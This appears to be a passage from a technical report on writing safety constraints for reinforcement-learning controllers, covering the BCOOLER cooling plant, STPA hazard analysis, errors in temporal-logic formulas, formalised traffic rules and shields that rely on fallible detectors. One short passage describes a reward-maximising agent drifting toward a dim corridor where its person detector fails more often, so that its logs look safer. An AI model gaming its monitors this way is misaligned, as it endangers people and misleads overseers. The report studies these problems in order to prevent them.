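At 70°F outside, halfway between the two, the target r is 46°F, and adding the tolerance of 3 degrees makes the limit 49°F. The inner minimum stops the target from rising above 50°F in cold weather, and the maximum stops it from falling below 42°F in hot weather. On a 90°F day, the target is therefore 42°F and the limit is 45°F. The outer minimum applies the ceiling, which matters at 60°F outside, where the limit would otherwise be 53°F.

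Suppose somebody swaps the two water temperatures, entering 42°F for mild weather and 50°F for hot. The inner minimum can no longer exceed 42°F, so the outer maximum, and therefore the limit, is 50°F in all weather. On the 90°F day, the limit allows water five degrees warmer than the manager intended. The formula still returns a plausible number, and an agent could obey it perfectly.

The swapped values are hypothetical, but the team did find similar errors in its data. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. Water at 10°C is 50°F, which exceeds a limit of 45°F, but a program that ignores units compares 10 with 45 and reports no violation.

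### Finding and repairing faulty constraints

Constraints that are reasonable separately can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one rule requires at least two pumps when demand is high, and another allows only one pump during maintenance. If demand is high during maintenance, no number of pumps satisfies both rules. The risk grows with the number of constraints. In BCOOLER, the action constraints alone reduced a coarse grid of about 10 million possible actions to about 100,000, before the agent applied the observation constraints.

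The team discovered in two ways that it had over-constrained the agent. First, BCOOLER sometimes produced no action because its filters had removed every candidate. The existing controller then took over while the team identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. Second, engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the existing controller's. Several times, the existing controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the constraints.

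BCOOLER satisfied the written limits on sensor readings most of the time, at a rate similar to the existing controller's. In some cases both controllers violated a limit because it was too tight, so the written list ruled out some of the plant's normal operation. Luo and colleagues take this as further evidence that it is hard to choose an appropriate set of constraints.

Both ways of finding errors work best for constraints that forbid too much. A missing constraint gives the agent more actions to choose from, so it never leaves the agent without one, and it may even increase the energy savings. Engineers could look for actions that the existing controller never took, but some of the savings came from such actions. For example, BCOOLER sometimes made the water in the cooling towers colder than the existing controller would have, which used more power there but less in the plant as a whole.

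Human judgment was the main protection against a missing constraint. The team and the building-management provider could each switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. People are better at recognising bad decisions than at listing them in advance, but this safeguard depended on someone watching at the right moment.

### How typical are the cooling plants?

Few learning controllers are used in real buildings, so there is little evidence to compare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems, cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the studies they examined had applied reinforcement learning in real buildings. Wang and Hong blamed training that is slow and needs a lot of data, weak security and robustness, and poor generalisation. They did not list writing constraints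 as a separate obstacle, but designers who work only in simulation may not have had to face it.

A short list can be enough for a small system. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a learning controller chose thermostat settings in occupied housing. A fixed safety layer blocked any setting below 17°C, and the thermostat's own software limited the range further. This was enough because the agent only requested a temperature, and existing equipment controlled how to reach it. According to the paper, controlling the equipment directly would need explicit limits, since unbounded commands could cause physical damage.

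*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complex case, an agent that recommends valve positions for 104 cooling units in a hotel. So far it has run only in "shadow" mode, in which the system records its recommendations without carrying them out, so its effect on comfort and energy use is still unknown. Fixed rules limit how the valves may move. For example, a command may change a valve's position by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes.

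That rule is easy to write because it concerns only the valve. It doesn't directly constrain conditions in the room, and a fully open valve could close in 50 minutes without breaking it. Ali and colleagues put comfort into the reward instead. They gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because an agent could earn one by closing the valve while the room became uncomfortable.

In the historical records, the fans in the smaller units were always on, but the first live readings showed them off in 23% of control cycles. A designer who used those records to list possible hazards would have had no reason to consider a unit with its fan off.

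Other deployments keep the list manageable by giving the agent less to control. Rawat finds that production systems usually restrict reinforcement learning to a narrow component and leave the surrounding controller in place. One DeepMind system for compressing YouTube videos chooses a single number for each frame, and its constraint is a limit on the video's bitrate. BCOOLER, by contrast, controlled more kinds of equipment than its predecessor in Google's data centres and had to handle significantly more constraints as a result. Listing constraints therefore becomes harder as the agent controls more.

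### How a list goes out of date

Even a complete list may become incomplete as the system changes. A chiller's performance declines over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then jumps when somebody cleans it, so a limit set before the cleaning may not suit the machine afterward. During BCOOLER's live tests, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed its commands to the equipment.

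The meaning of a constraint can change while its wording stays the same. BCOOLER had to keep the reading of the main supply sensor at or below 45°F. At one point, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller sensors were right, the water was 2°F too warm even though the agent satisfied the constraint. Recalibrating the main sensor or the chiller sensors would change the effect of the same command.

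A new task can require a different list of constraints. In cold weather, some cooling plants turn off the chillers' compressors and let the outside air cool the water. This mode has its own actions and constraints, so a list written for ordinary operation doesn't cover it.

An agent's surroundings also change, especially when it deals with people. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses health apps that learn when to send a person a prompt. The technology can change within a few years, altering the variables and the relationships between them, so designers have to revise and redeploy the system. For example, a constraint might allow five phone notifications a day. If users later receive prompts on a watch as well, the app could obey the constraint and still interrupt them ten times a day. Someone has to revisit the list of constraints after each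 such change, which is one reason for the interest in general penalties on side effects.

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers could reply that they have dealt with this problem for decades. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that transport, nuclear power and the military have long used structured methods to find hazards before an accident happens. The designer of a learning system could use such methods instead of relying on what a manager remembers.

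One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats an accident as a failure of control and not only as a chain of broken parts. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a drone that delivers parcels in a forest. Standard STPA has five steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss in some worst-case environment. For the drone, the losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.
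2. They draw a diagram of what controls what, including the feedback that each controller receives.
3. They examine each control action and ask how it could cause a hazard. A command might be missing, too large, too late or wrong for the situation.
4. They ask why the unsafe action might occur. Fog might hide an obstacle from the drone's sensors, for example.
5. They turn the answers into safety requirements.

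The second step is difficult with a neural network, which has no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They propose testing each phase under disturbances such as sensor noise, slow motors, fog and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. If landing proves sensitive to wind, the designer can train the agent in more wind or penalise hard landings. The team then repeats the analysis on the retrained agent.

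*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, derives constraints by inverting hazards. For example, "the drone comes too close to an obstacle" becomes "the drone must keep its distance". Further constraints state what the system should do if it enters a hazardous state anyway. Constraints are easy to derive this way, but a hazard that the analysts missed in the first step produces no constraint.

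In the drone example, the two system-level constraints require the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and to detect and correct any violation of that distance. Both come from the first hazard, and neither covers an excessive manoeuvre. The drone may fly at up to 15 metres per second, so it could pass 30 centimetres from a walker's head at that speed and still satisfy both constraints. A worked example need not be complete, and the later steps could add requirements, but tests under wind and fog mainly uncover new ways of reaching hazards already on the list. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee and that people still have to interpret the results by hand.

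Some evidence suggests that STPA finds important problems with modest effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study supports using STPA, but it does not show how many other defects the engineers missed.

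### How much does hazard analysis miss?

Nobody has a complete list of hazards to check a hazard analysis against. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing an analysis with the incidents that occur over a system's lifetime, but notes that researchers often just compare one method with another. Several such comparisons have favoured STPA, especially for finding problems that arise when components interact.

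Potts and colleagues compared two other methods at a clinic service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. They held two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups had different members but the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's work. One group spent two hours asking "what if" questions about each step and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a more formal analysis of how each step could fail and found 72. Each group found fewer than half of the risks the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already identified through staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

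A formula that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough idea of the total. If the two workshops found risks independently, and m risks appeared on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{61\times 72}{m}.$$

Since m was at most 30, the estimate is at least 146. The two lists together would contain at least 103 different risks, leaving at least 43 that neither workshop found. These numbers are only illustrative. The true total would be higher than estimated if sharing facilitators made the lists more alike, and lower if the two methods steered people towards different kinds of risk.

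Comparing a hazard analysis with actual incidents tests it more directly. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a UK radiotherapy centre compared its analysis with 38 incidents and found that it had failed to anticipate 13 of them, about a third. That count excludes any missed hazard that had not yet caused an incident. Neither the centre nor the clinic used STPA or studied a learning system, so their results may not carry over to STPA analyses of learning systems.

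There is less evidence for learning systems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also examines how developers build the machine-learning component and what its individual functions do. In its comparison, standard STPA found only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA gave more complete results but was more complex and took longer. The comparison comes from the same paper that proposed DeepSTPA, and it does not establish how many hazards both methods missed.

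Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining their results with other sources, such as records of past incidents. A newly deployed agent has few such records, and those from the controller it replaces cover only what that controller did.

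## Writing safety rules in a formal language

A rule can go wrong even when everybody has spotted the hazard and agrees about it. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to deliver linen, and the staff worry that it will spread infection from a ward that still needs disinfecting. Their rule is "do not enter the ward until it is cleaned". In linear temporal logic (LTL), the natural translation is

$$\neg\text{enter}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{clean},$$

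where U is the standard "until" operator. It requires "clean" to become true at some moment and "enter" to be false at every moment before that. The formula therefore also requires somebody to clean the ward eventually, which the staff never meant as a condition on the robot. Their meaning needs the "weak until" operator W, which drops the requirement that cleaning happens:

$$\neg\text{enter}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{clean}\;\equiv\;(\neg\text{enter}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{clean})\;\lor\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{enter}.$$

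Here G means "always".

Suppose the cleaners never come and the robot stays outside forever. "Enter" and "clean" are false at every moment, so this sequence of events satisfies the second formula and violates the first, although nothing unsafe has happened. In practice, a shield that allows for the worst case would find no action that satisfies the first formula, because the robot cannot make the cleaners come.

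The weak version has a gap of its own. After the first cleaning it imposes no further condition, so the robot may enter when the next infectious patient has just left. If "discharge" marks the moment such a patient leaves, the formula

$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(\text{discharge}\rightarrow(\neg\text{enter}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{clean})\big)$$

renews the rule each time. All three formulas sound much like the original sentence when somebody reads them aloud.

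### How people misread temporal logic

People who know the logic make such mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university wrote questions for each other and answered them, which gave the researchers a list of suspected misconceptions. The second round tested 57 students in the next year's course, and the third tested 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. Participants in the last three rounds translated formulas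 into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. The examples were simple, such as a panel with three lights.

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. Participants got 23%, 15% and 24% of the translations into English wrong in rounds two, three and four. They got 47%, 28% and 47% of the translations from English into formulas wrong, and this is the direction a designer needs. The table shows the main types of error. Each cell gives the number of answers with that error in rounds two, three and four, and one answer can contain several errors.

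| Error | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or adding "always" | 13, 5, 4 | 47, 7, 10 |
| Leaving out or adding "eventually" | 5, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 3 |
| Another missing condition | 6, 1, 0 | 30, 4, 8 |
| Using the wrong time operator, or one too many | 0, 1, 0 | 22, 1, 2 |
| Right condition at the wrong moment | 18, 3, 3 | 11, 3, 3 |
| Treating "until" as the weak version | 26, 2, 6 | 2, 0, 0 |
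| Assuming that the first condition of "until" must stop when the second begins | 15, 1, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Total answers | 285, 87, 55 | 285, 58, 55 |

The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Someone might translate "if the alarm sounds, the robot stops" as alarm → stop, which applies only to the first moment. If the alarm is silent when the robot starts, the robot has satisfied the formula and can ignore every later alarm.

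Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made a different mistake when they tried to write that a light is on in exactly one state. Applied to a robot that must give a patient exactly one dose of a medicine, their formula would be

$$\mathsf{F}\,(\text{dose}\land\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{dose}),$$

where F means "eventually" and X means "in the next state". This says that at some moment the robot gives a dose and afterwards never gives another. A robot that gives three doses and then stops satisfies it, because no dose follows the third. The correct formula also rules out earlier doses:

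$$\neg\text{dose}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\text{dose}\land\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{dose}).$$

About half of the students in the second round misread "until" in the way that causes the mistake about the ward. Few of the writing errors took that form, but participants misused "until" in other ways, and Greenman and colleagues had little confidence in participants' ability to use it properly.

These rates may not match those in engineering projects. The participants worked from short, abstract prompts and were not supposed to use software to test what their formulas meant. Some of the English was also ambiguous. In the second round, 18 of the answers were correct under another reasonable reading, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must start off. On the other hand, safety rules are often longer than these formulas, and checking software misses mistakes when a system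 and its formula are wrong in the same way.

### From traffic law to formulas

Traffic laws are already written, and courts have interpreted many of them, but formalising them is still slow. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) calls encoding an entire traffic code arduous and notes that researchers often start with a part of it, such as the rules for motorways.

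Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, did this for German dual carriageways. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, signalling and poor visibility. For each rule, they separated the situation in which it applies (the premise) from the behaviour it requires (the conclusion). They then looked for exceptions and added the negation of each one to the premise. Finally, they broke both parts down into statements that a computer can evaluate. Each rule then has the form

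$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{premise}\rightarrow\text{conclusion}).$$

German law forbids overtaking on the right, for example, but makes exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic, and built-up areas other than motorways. The premise is therefore

$$\neg\text{diverging}\land\neg\text{acceleration}\land\neg\text{dense}\land(\neg\text{built-up}\lor\text{motorway}).$$

The conclusion forbids a car from being first behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it. Without the brackets in the premise, "and" would bind more tightly than "or", and the premise would be true on every motorway. The ban would then cover dense motorway traffic, which the law exempts.

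Many of the legal terms had no precise meaning. The law does not define overtaking, and earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and returning. Esterle and colleagues followed court rulings that passing is enough. The law also requires an overtaking driver to go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court had set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, so the team also used that figure for cars. They found no figure for dense traffic that an autonomous vehicle could use, so they chose their own threshold of at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. A different threshold would change which drivers break the rule against overtaking on the right.

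They then checked six formalised rules against recordings of people driving at a merge in Germany and on a motorway in China. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese one violated their formula for the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both places, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind.

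A high violation rate can mean bad driving or a bad formula. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a rate near 100% probably indicates an error in the formula, and the recordings helped them find errors in the basic statements. A rate of 8% is harder to interpret. They found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including a driver reaction time of one second. The Chinese figures also come from judging drivers against German rules. This kind of test mainly reveals formulas that are too strict, because if a formula failed to forbid something dangerous, drivers who did it would appear to be obeying the law.

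### What to do with vague terms

*Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company. The team identified over 160 provisions of the German traffic act that matter for motorway driving and turned 111 of them into formal rules. Most of the rest only defined terms. The formal rules needed more than 600 terms, and the team could not fully define nearly 60 of them, so only 62% of the 111 rules were completely formalised.

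One obstacle was the word "generally". The law says that a driver must generally keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Convoys and cars moving off after waiting in traffic are exceptions, but nobody can list every exception. The team therefore wrote two formulas, one for cases where a driver has certainly obeyed the rule and one for cases where a driver has certainly broken it.

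Let N mean that neither vehicle is in a convoy, and S that N is true and the car is also going faster than 10 metres per second. For a car behind another vehicle, let D mean that the distance is large enough. The two formulas are then

$$\text{certainly obeyed}:\;N\rightarrow D,\qquad \text{certainly broken}:\;S\land\neg D.$$

The table applies them to a car that is following too closely.

| Situation | Certainly obeyed | Certainly broken |
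|---|---|---|
| In a convoy | Yes | No |
| Not in a convoy, at 5 metres per second | No | No |
| Not in a convoy, at 20 metres per second | No | Yes |

In the middle case, the formulas do not determine whether the rule is broken. A court can decide such a case later, but a cost function has to return a number at every step. Returning 0 lets the agent follow too closely at low speed without any cost, while returning 1 penalises a car for moving off normally in a queue. The designer has to choose the value, since the law does not specify one.

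Having two formulas also helps reveal some mistakes. If somebody forgets to exclude convoys from the second formula, a convoy at 20 metres per second would count as both certainly obeying the rule and certainly breaking it, and a program can detect that contradiction. But if somebody enters the wrong speed in the second formula, the two may remain consistent, and no logical check would find the error.

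Even in a consistent formula, a word can mean something different from what the people who wrote the law meant by it. Westhofen and colleagues describe an engineer who trains a car to recognise vehicles using only examples with wheels, while a lawyer assumes that a vehicle need not have any. They expect that a system and a legal expert will never agree perfectly on traffic rules. They aim instead for the expert to agree nearly every time the system classifies a situation as lawful.

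### Rules that conflict

Rules can each be accurate and still conflict. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two contradict each other. When cars collide in a zipper merge, courts have often divided the blame between the drivers. Alves and Schwammberger (2022) give another example in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*. One rule requires cars to stop at a red light, and another allows them to turn at a red light where there is a green arrow. They plan to find such conflicts with software that examines combinations of rules.

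If one rule is clearly an exception to another, the designer can write the exception into the general rule's premise. Some logics instead let a specific rule override a general one, and *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) uses one of these for Queensland's overtaking rules. These methods do not help when a car cannot satisfy two rules at once and neither is an exception to the other.

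A *rulebook* addresses this by ranking the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the idea, which the company nuTonomy used to specify how its self-driving cars should behave. The ranking need not be complete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example in which some rules have equal priority and others have no defined order. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) removes the undefined cases by sorting the rules into classes and ranking every class.

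To compare two possible paths, the car scores how badly each would violate each rule. It starts with the highest-priority class of rules that either path violates and ranks the path with the lower score first. If the scores are equal, it compares scores for the next class down.

Suppose a van is blocking part of the lane and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The highest rule is to keep a set distance from pedestrians, the next is not to cross a solid line, and the lowest is to arrive on time. The car could squeeze past the van and pass 30 centimetres too close to the pedestrian, or it could cross the line by half a metre. Of these two, the ranking favours crossing the line. Waiting behind the van ranks better still, however long the van stays, because it breaks only the lowest rule. A strict ranking cannot express the view that an hour's delay is worse than briefly crossing a line. Weights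 could express it, but the designer would have to choose them, which is the difficulty Roy and colleagues found with penalties.

The right ranking also depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to drive against the flow of traffic because making progress matters more than obeying the rules of the road. The benchmark therefore provides its rankings only as reference points. Alves and Schwammberger also conclude that nobody can define one ranking for every situation. A designer then needs further rules for when each ranking applies, and those can also contain mistakes.

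### Can people check a formula?

Someone other than the author could read a formula before an agent uses it. Researchers often recommend formal rules, arguing that people can understand them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. None had tested it by asking people other than their own authors to interpret the formulas.

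Siu and colleagues ran such a test with signal temporal logic (STL), which can state conditions on measured quantities over set periods, such as "the speed stays below 2 metres per second for the next ten seconds". They recruited 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from formal-methods research groups. They reviewed what the participants wrote about their experience and classed 13 as familiar with formal methods and 49 as unfamiliar. All participants received an introduction to the notation, as well as practice questions with feedback.

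The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red ones, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's plans. They chose one of three answers:

- The constraints are valid, because every plan that satisfies them wins the game.
- They are invalid, because no plan can satisfy them.
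- They are invalid, because some plan satisfies them and still lets the blue team lose.

The last answer describes a specification failure.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and earned more money for more correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% or so expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but slightly worse than the average of about 50% that someone would have scored by approving every case, since half of the 60 cases were valid.

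Participants mostly erred by approving invalid constraints. Most of their answers were right when the constraints were valid and wrong when the constraints allowed the blue team to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering every plan that the constraints allowed. The same habit in a safety review would lead people to approve dangerous rules.

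People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. Participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. More complicated formulas were not significantly harder, although all the formulas were fairly simple. Each case appeared as a raw formula, English text, or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

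The result does not measure how well a trained reviewer would do on a real robot. The participants were new to the game, and a wrong answer only cost them a small payment. The experts were also used to writing specifications rather than auditing them. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Greenman's study, they found that its participants also had more trouble recognising that a sequence of events violated a formula than that it satisfied one. Greenman's participants did better overall, but they had only two answers to choose from and judged one sequence at a time.

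### Training, notation and tools

Defenders of formal rules can reply that people learn difficult notations all the time, and some evidence supports this. The researchers in Greenman's third round made fewer writing errors than the students, though they still got 28% wrong. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier studies of Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

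Greenman and colleagues argue from education research that telling learners the right answer is unlikely to be enough, and that learners need to work through problems themselves. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built a program on this principle that gives learners exercises targeting known misconceptions and adapts to their strengths and weaknesses.

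Better notation can prevent some errors. The students in the second round used a language called Electrum, in which "after Red" means that the red light is on in the next state. Some of them wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they might in English. Electrum read this as "Red and after (not Red)" and accepted the formula with the wrong meaning. The fourth round used `next_state` instead of "after", and the results suggested that this helped. The board of the related language Alloy also agreed to insert "and" only at line breaks, so such a formula will now cause an error. But these changes cannot correct every misunderstanding, since the participants in Siu's study did no better with formulas already translated into English. Automatic translation from English into logic has the same limit if a person has to approve the result.

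Another approach spares the designer from writing a formula at all. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program works out the formula by asking the user to accept or reject short sequences of events. In its example, the user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects both at the same moment. The program's current guess is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(\text{pickup}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{X}\,\text{deliver}),$$

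which says that a delivery must follow every pickup. It looks for another formula that fits the answers so far and for a sequence on which the two disagree. It then asks about two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects this, so the program has to drop its guess, which would have allowed it.

This is plausibly easier. When students in Greenman's second round judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula, the team traced only 64 of 513 answers (about 12%) to a misreading. The user of such a program only needs to know which behaviour is acceptable and doesn't have to understand the formula. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example runs beside a formula, or asking them to choose between several formulas, but they did not test either idea.

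However, the program can only generate questions about events that it has names for. If nobody has given it a name for infectious patients, it will never generate a question about whether the robot may enter the ward after one has left.

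## Detecting violations and setting limits

Suppose the hospital robot must never enter a square of floor, or cell, where a person is standing. In temporal logic the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\text{enter}\land\text{occupied}),$$

and few people would misread it. But something has to decide at each moment whether "occupied" is true. That is the labelling function's job, and for a statement like this one the labelling function is usually a neural network that learned to recognise people from labelled camera images. It makes mistakes, while the proofs behind most shields assume that every label is correct.

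### A shield with a fallible detector

Suppose the detector misses 1% of occupied cells, and on 1,000 occasions the robot is about to enter a cell with a person in it. On average, the detector reports 990 of these cells as occupied, and the shield blocks the robot. It reports the other ten as empty, and the robot drives in. The shield's log records only the detector's labels and the robot's actions, so it contains 990 blocked moves, ten moves into cells labeled empty, and no violations.

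The average of ten misses in 1,000 encounters holds whether or not the misses are independent, as long as each encounter has a 1% chance of a miss, but independence affects how they are spread out. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. If they share a cause, such as children being shorter than anyone in the training images, the robot might have no misses for months and then ten in one afternoon on a children's ward. A second look also helps less when misses share a cause. Two independent looks would both miss an occupied cell only once in 10,000 times, but if dim light caused the first miss, a second look in the same light will probably miss too.

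The miss rate can also change as the agent learns. For example, a detector might miss 1% of people in a bright corridor and 20% in a dim one, with people equally common in both. The shield blocks fewer moves in the dim corridor, and each blocked move delays the robot, so an agent that maximises reward learns to prefer the dim corridor. The log then records fewer blocked moves, which looks like an improvement even though the detector is missing a larger share of people.

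A constrained Markov decision process has the same weakness, because its cost also comes from a detector. If a fraction c of steps are truly unsafe, and the detector misses a fraction m of those and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the safe ones, the recorded rate is

$$(1-m)\,c+f\,(1-c).$$

With a miss rate of m = 0.2 and no false alarms, an algorithm that holds the recorded rate at 0.01 allows a true rate of 0.0125. With m = 0.01 and a false alarm rate of f = 0.02, the recorded rate is at least 0.02 even if the robot never does anything unsafe, so no policy can meet the limit of 0.01.

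Some conditions have no direct sensor. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. If a designer defines "object secured" as "gripper closed", the system will label the object secured even when the gripper is empty. Even temperature readings can be misleading, as they were in the cooling plant, where the sensors disagreed.

A missed person is a specification failure in this report's terms, because the robot satisfied the constraint that the machine checks, which consists of the formula and its labelling function. Rereading the formula would not reveal the error, so somebody has to compare the labels with what was really in the cells.

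### Allowing for detection errors

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) design a shield that accounts for detection errors. They assume the designer knows exactly how actions change the state and already has a shield that would work if the agent could observe the true state.

1. The designer runs the detector on labelled data and counts how often each true state leads to each output. From the counts, a standard formula gives a range for each error rate. For instance, 10 misses in 1,000 images of occupied cells give a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.8%, whereas 1 miss in 100 gives about 0.03% to 5.4%.
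2. While the robot is running, the shield keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and detector output. Because the error rates are ranges, the result is a set of beliefs.
3. The shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the set, the original shield would allow that action with probability at least β.

Their worked example has two states, which could stand for an empty cell and an occupied one. Before the detector gives its output, the probability that the cell is empty lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector outputs "clear" for 70% to 90% of empty cells and for 20% to 40% of occupied ones. After a "clear", the lowest probability that the cell is empty is

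$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}=\frac{7}{13}\approx 0.54,$$

and the highest is about 0.87. If β is 0.6, the robot may not enter.

It could look again. Each further "clear" multiplies the lowest odds that the cell is empty by at least 0.7/0.4, so if the cell's state does not change, six in a row raise the lowest probability to 0.95. But this calculation assumes that the outputs are independent given the state. If a person is crouching behind a trolley, all six outputs may be wrong for the same reason. To account for this, the designer would have to think of the possibility in advance and include "hidden behind a trolley" as a separate state.

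Calculating the exact set of beliefs soon becomes impractical, because the number of extreme cases can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore calculate a larger, simpler set that contains it. Using the larger set can only make the shield stricter. They tested the method on four problems, including steering an aircraft along a runway by camera, and report better safety than existing methods. The version with a guarantee was practical for the smaller problems but not the largest. Another version, which only samples possible beliefs, needs less computation and worked on larger problems, but it has no guarantee.

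The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the detector's true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. A policy that visits different places does not invalidate the guarantee, because the method estimates a separate error rate for each state. Fog, a dirty lens or new staff uniforms could change the rates themselves, and the ranges allow for only small changes.

Another way to handle uncertain labels is to attach a probability to each one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this for reward machines, which are automata that track progress through a task and determine the reward. To turn a sensor reading into a probability, the method needs the event's prior probability, which it estimates from how often the event occurs in the environment.

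The estimate of how often cells are occupied matters a great deal. For example, a detector might miss 1% of occupied cells and raise a false alarm on 5% of empty ones. If 1% of cells are occupied, about one in 9,400 of the cells it reports as clear contains a person. If 30% are occupied, about one in 220 does. If those were the occupancy rates on a ward at night and during visiting hours, a designer who used only the night rate would underestimate the risk during visiting hours by a factor of about 40. The method also assumes that the statements are independent of one another given the sensor readings. "Person in the cell" and "trolley in the cell" probably violate this assumption, because people push trolleys.

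### What the model has to cover

Even with perfect labels, a shield has to predict what each action could lead to. Krasowski and colleagues allow the model to be much simpler than the real system, provided that it includes everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. In the hot-water tank's model, at most 2 litres flow in per second, so the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. A stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second would break the condition on the model. The valve must stay open for three seconds, so opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. If the model instead allows for 4 litres a second when the real maximum is 2, the shield forbids opening the valve at 88 litres or above. The tank never overflows, but the agent has fewer options for saving energy.

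Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, show how much a designer may need to know even for a simple robot. They want a learning agent to satisfy rules in signal temporal logic during every training episode. One of their examples is a surveillance drone that must regularly visit a charging station on a moving vehicle. The shield works out how much time the drone has to spare:

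$$b=\tau-\frac{D+v\tau}{u-w}.$$

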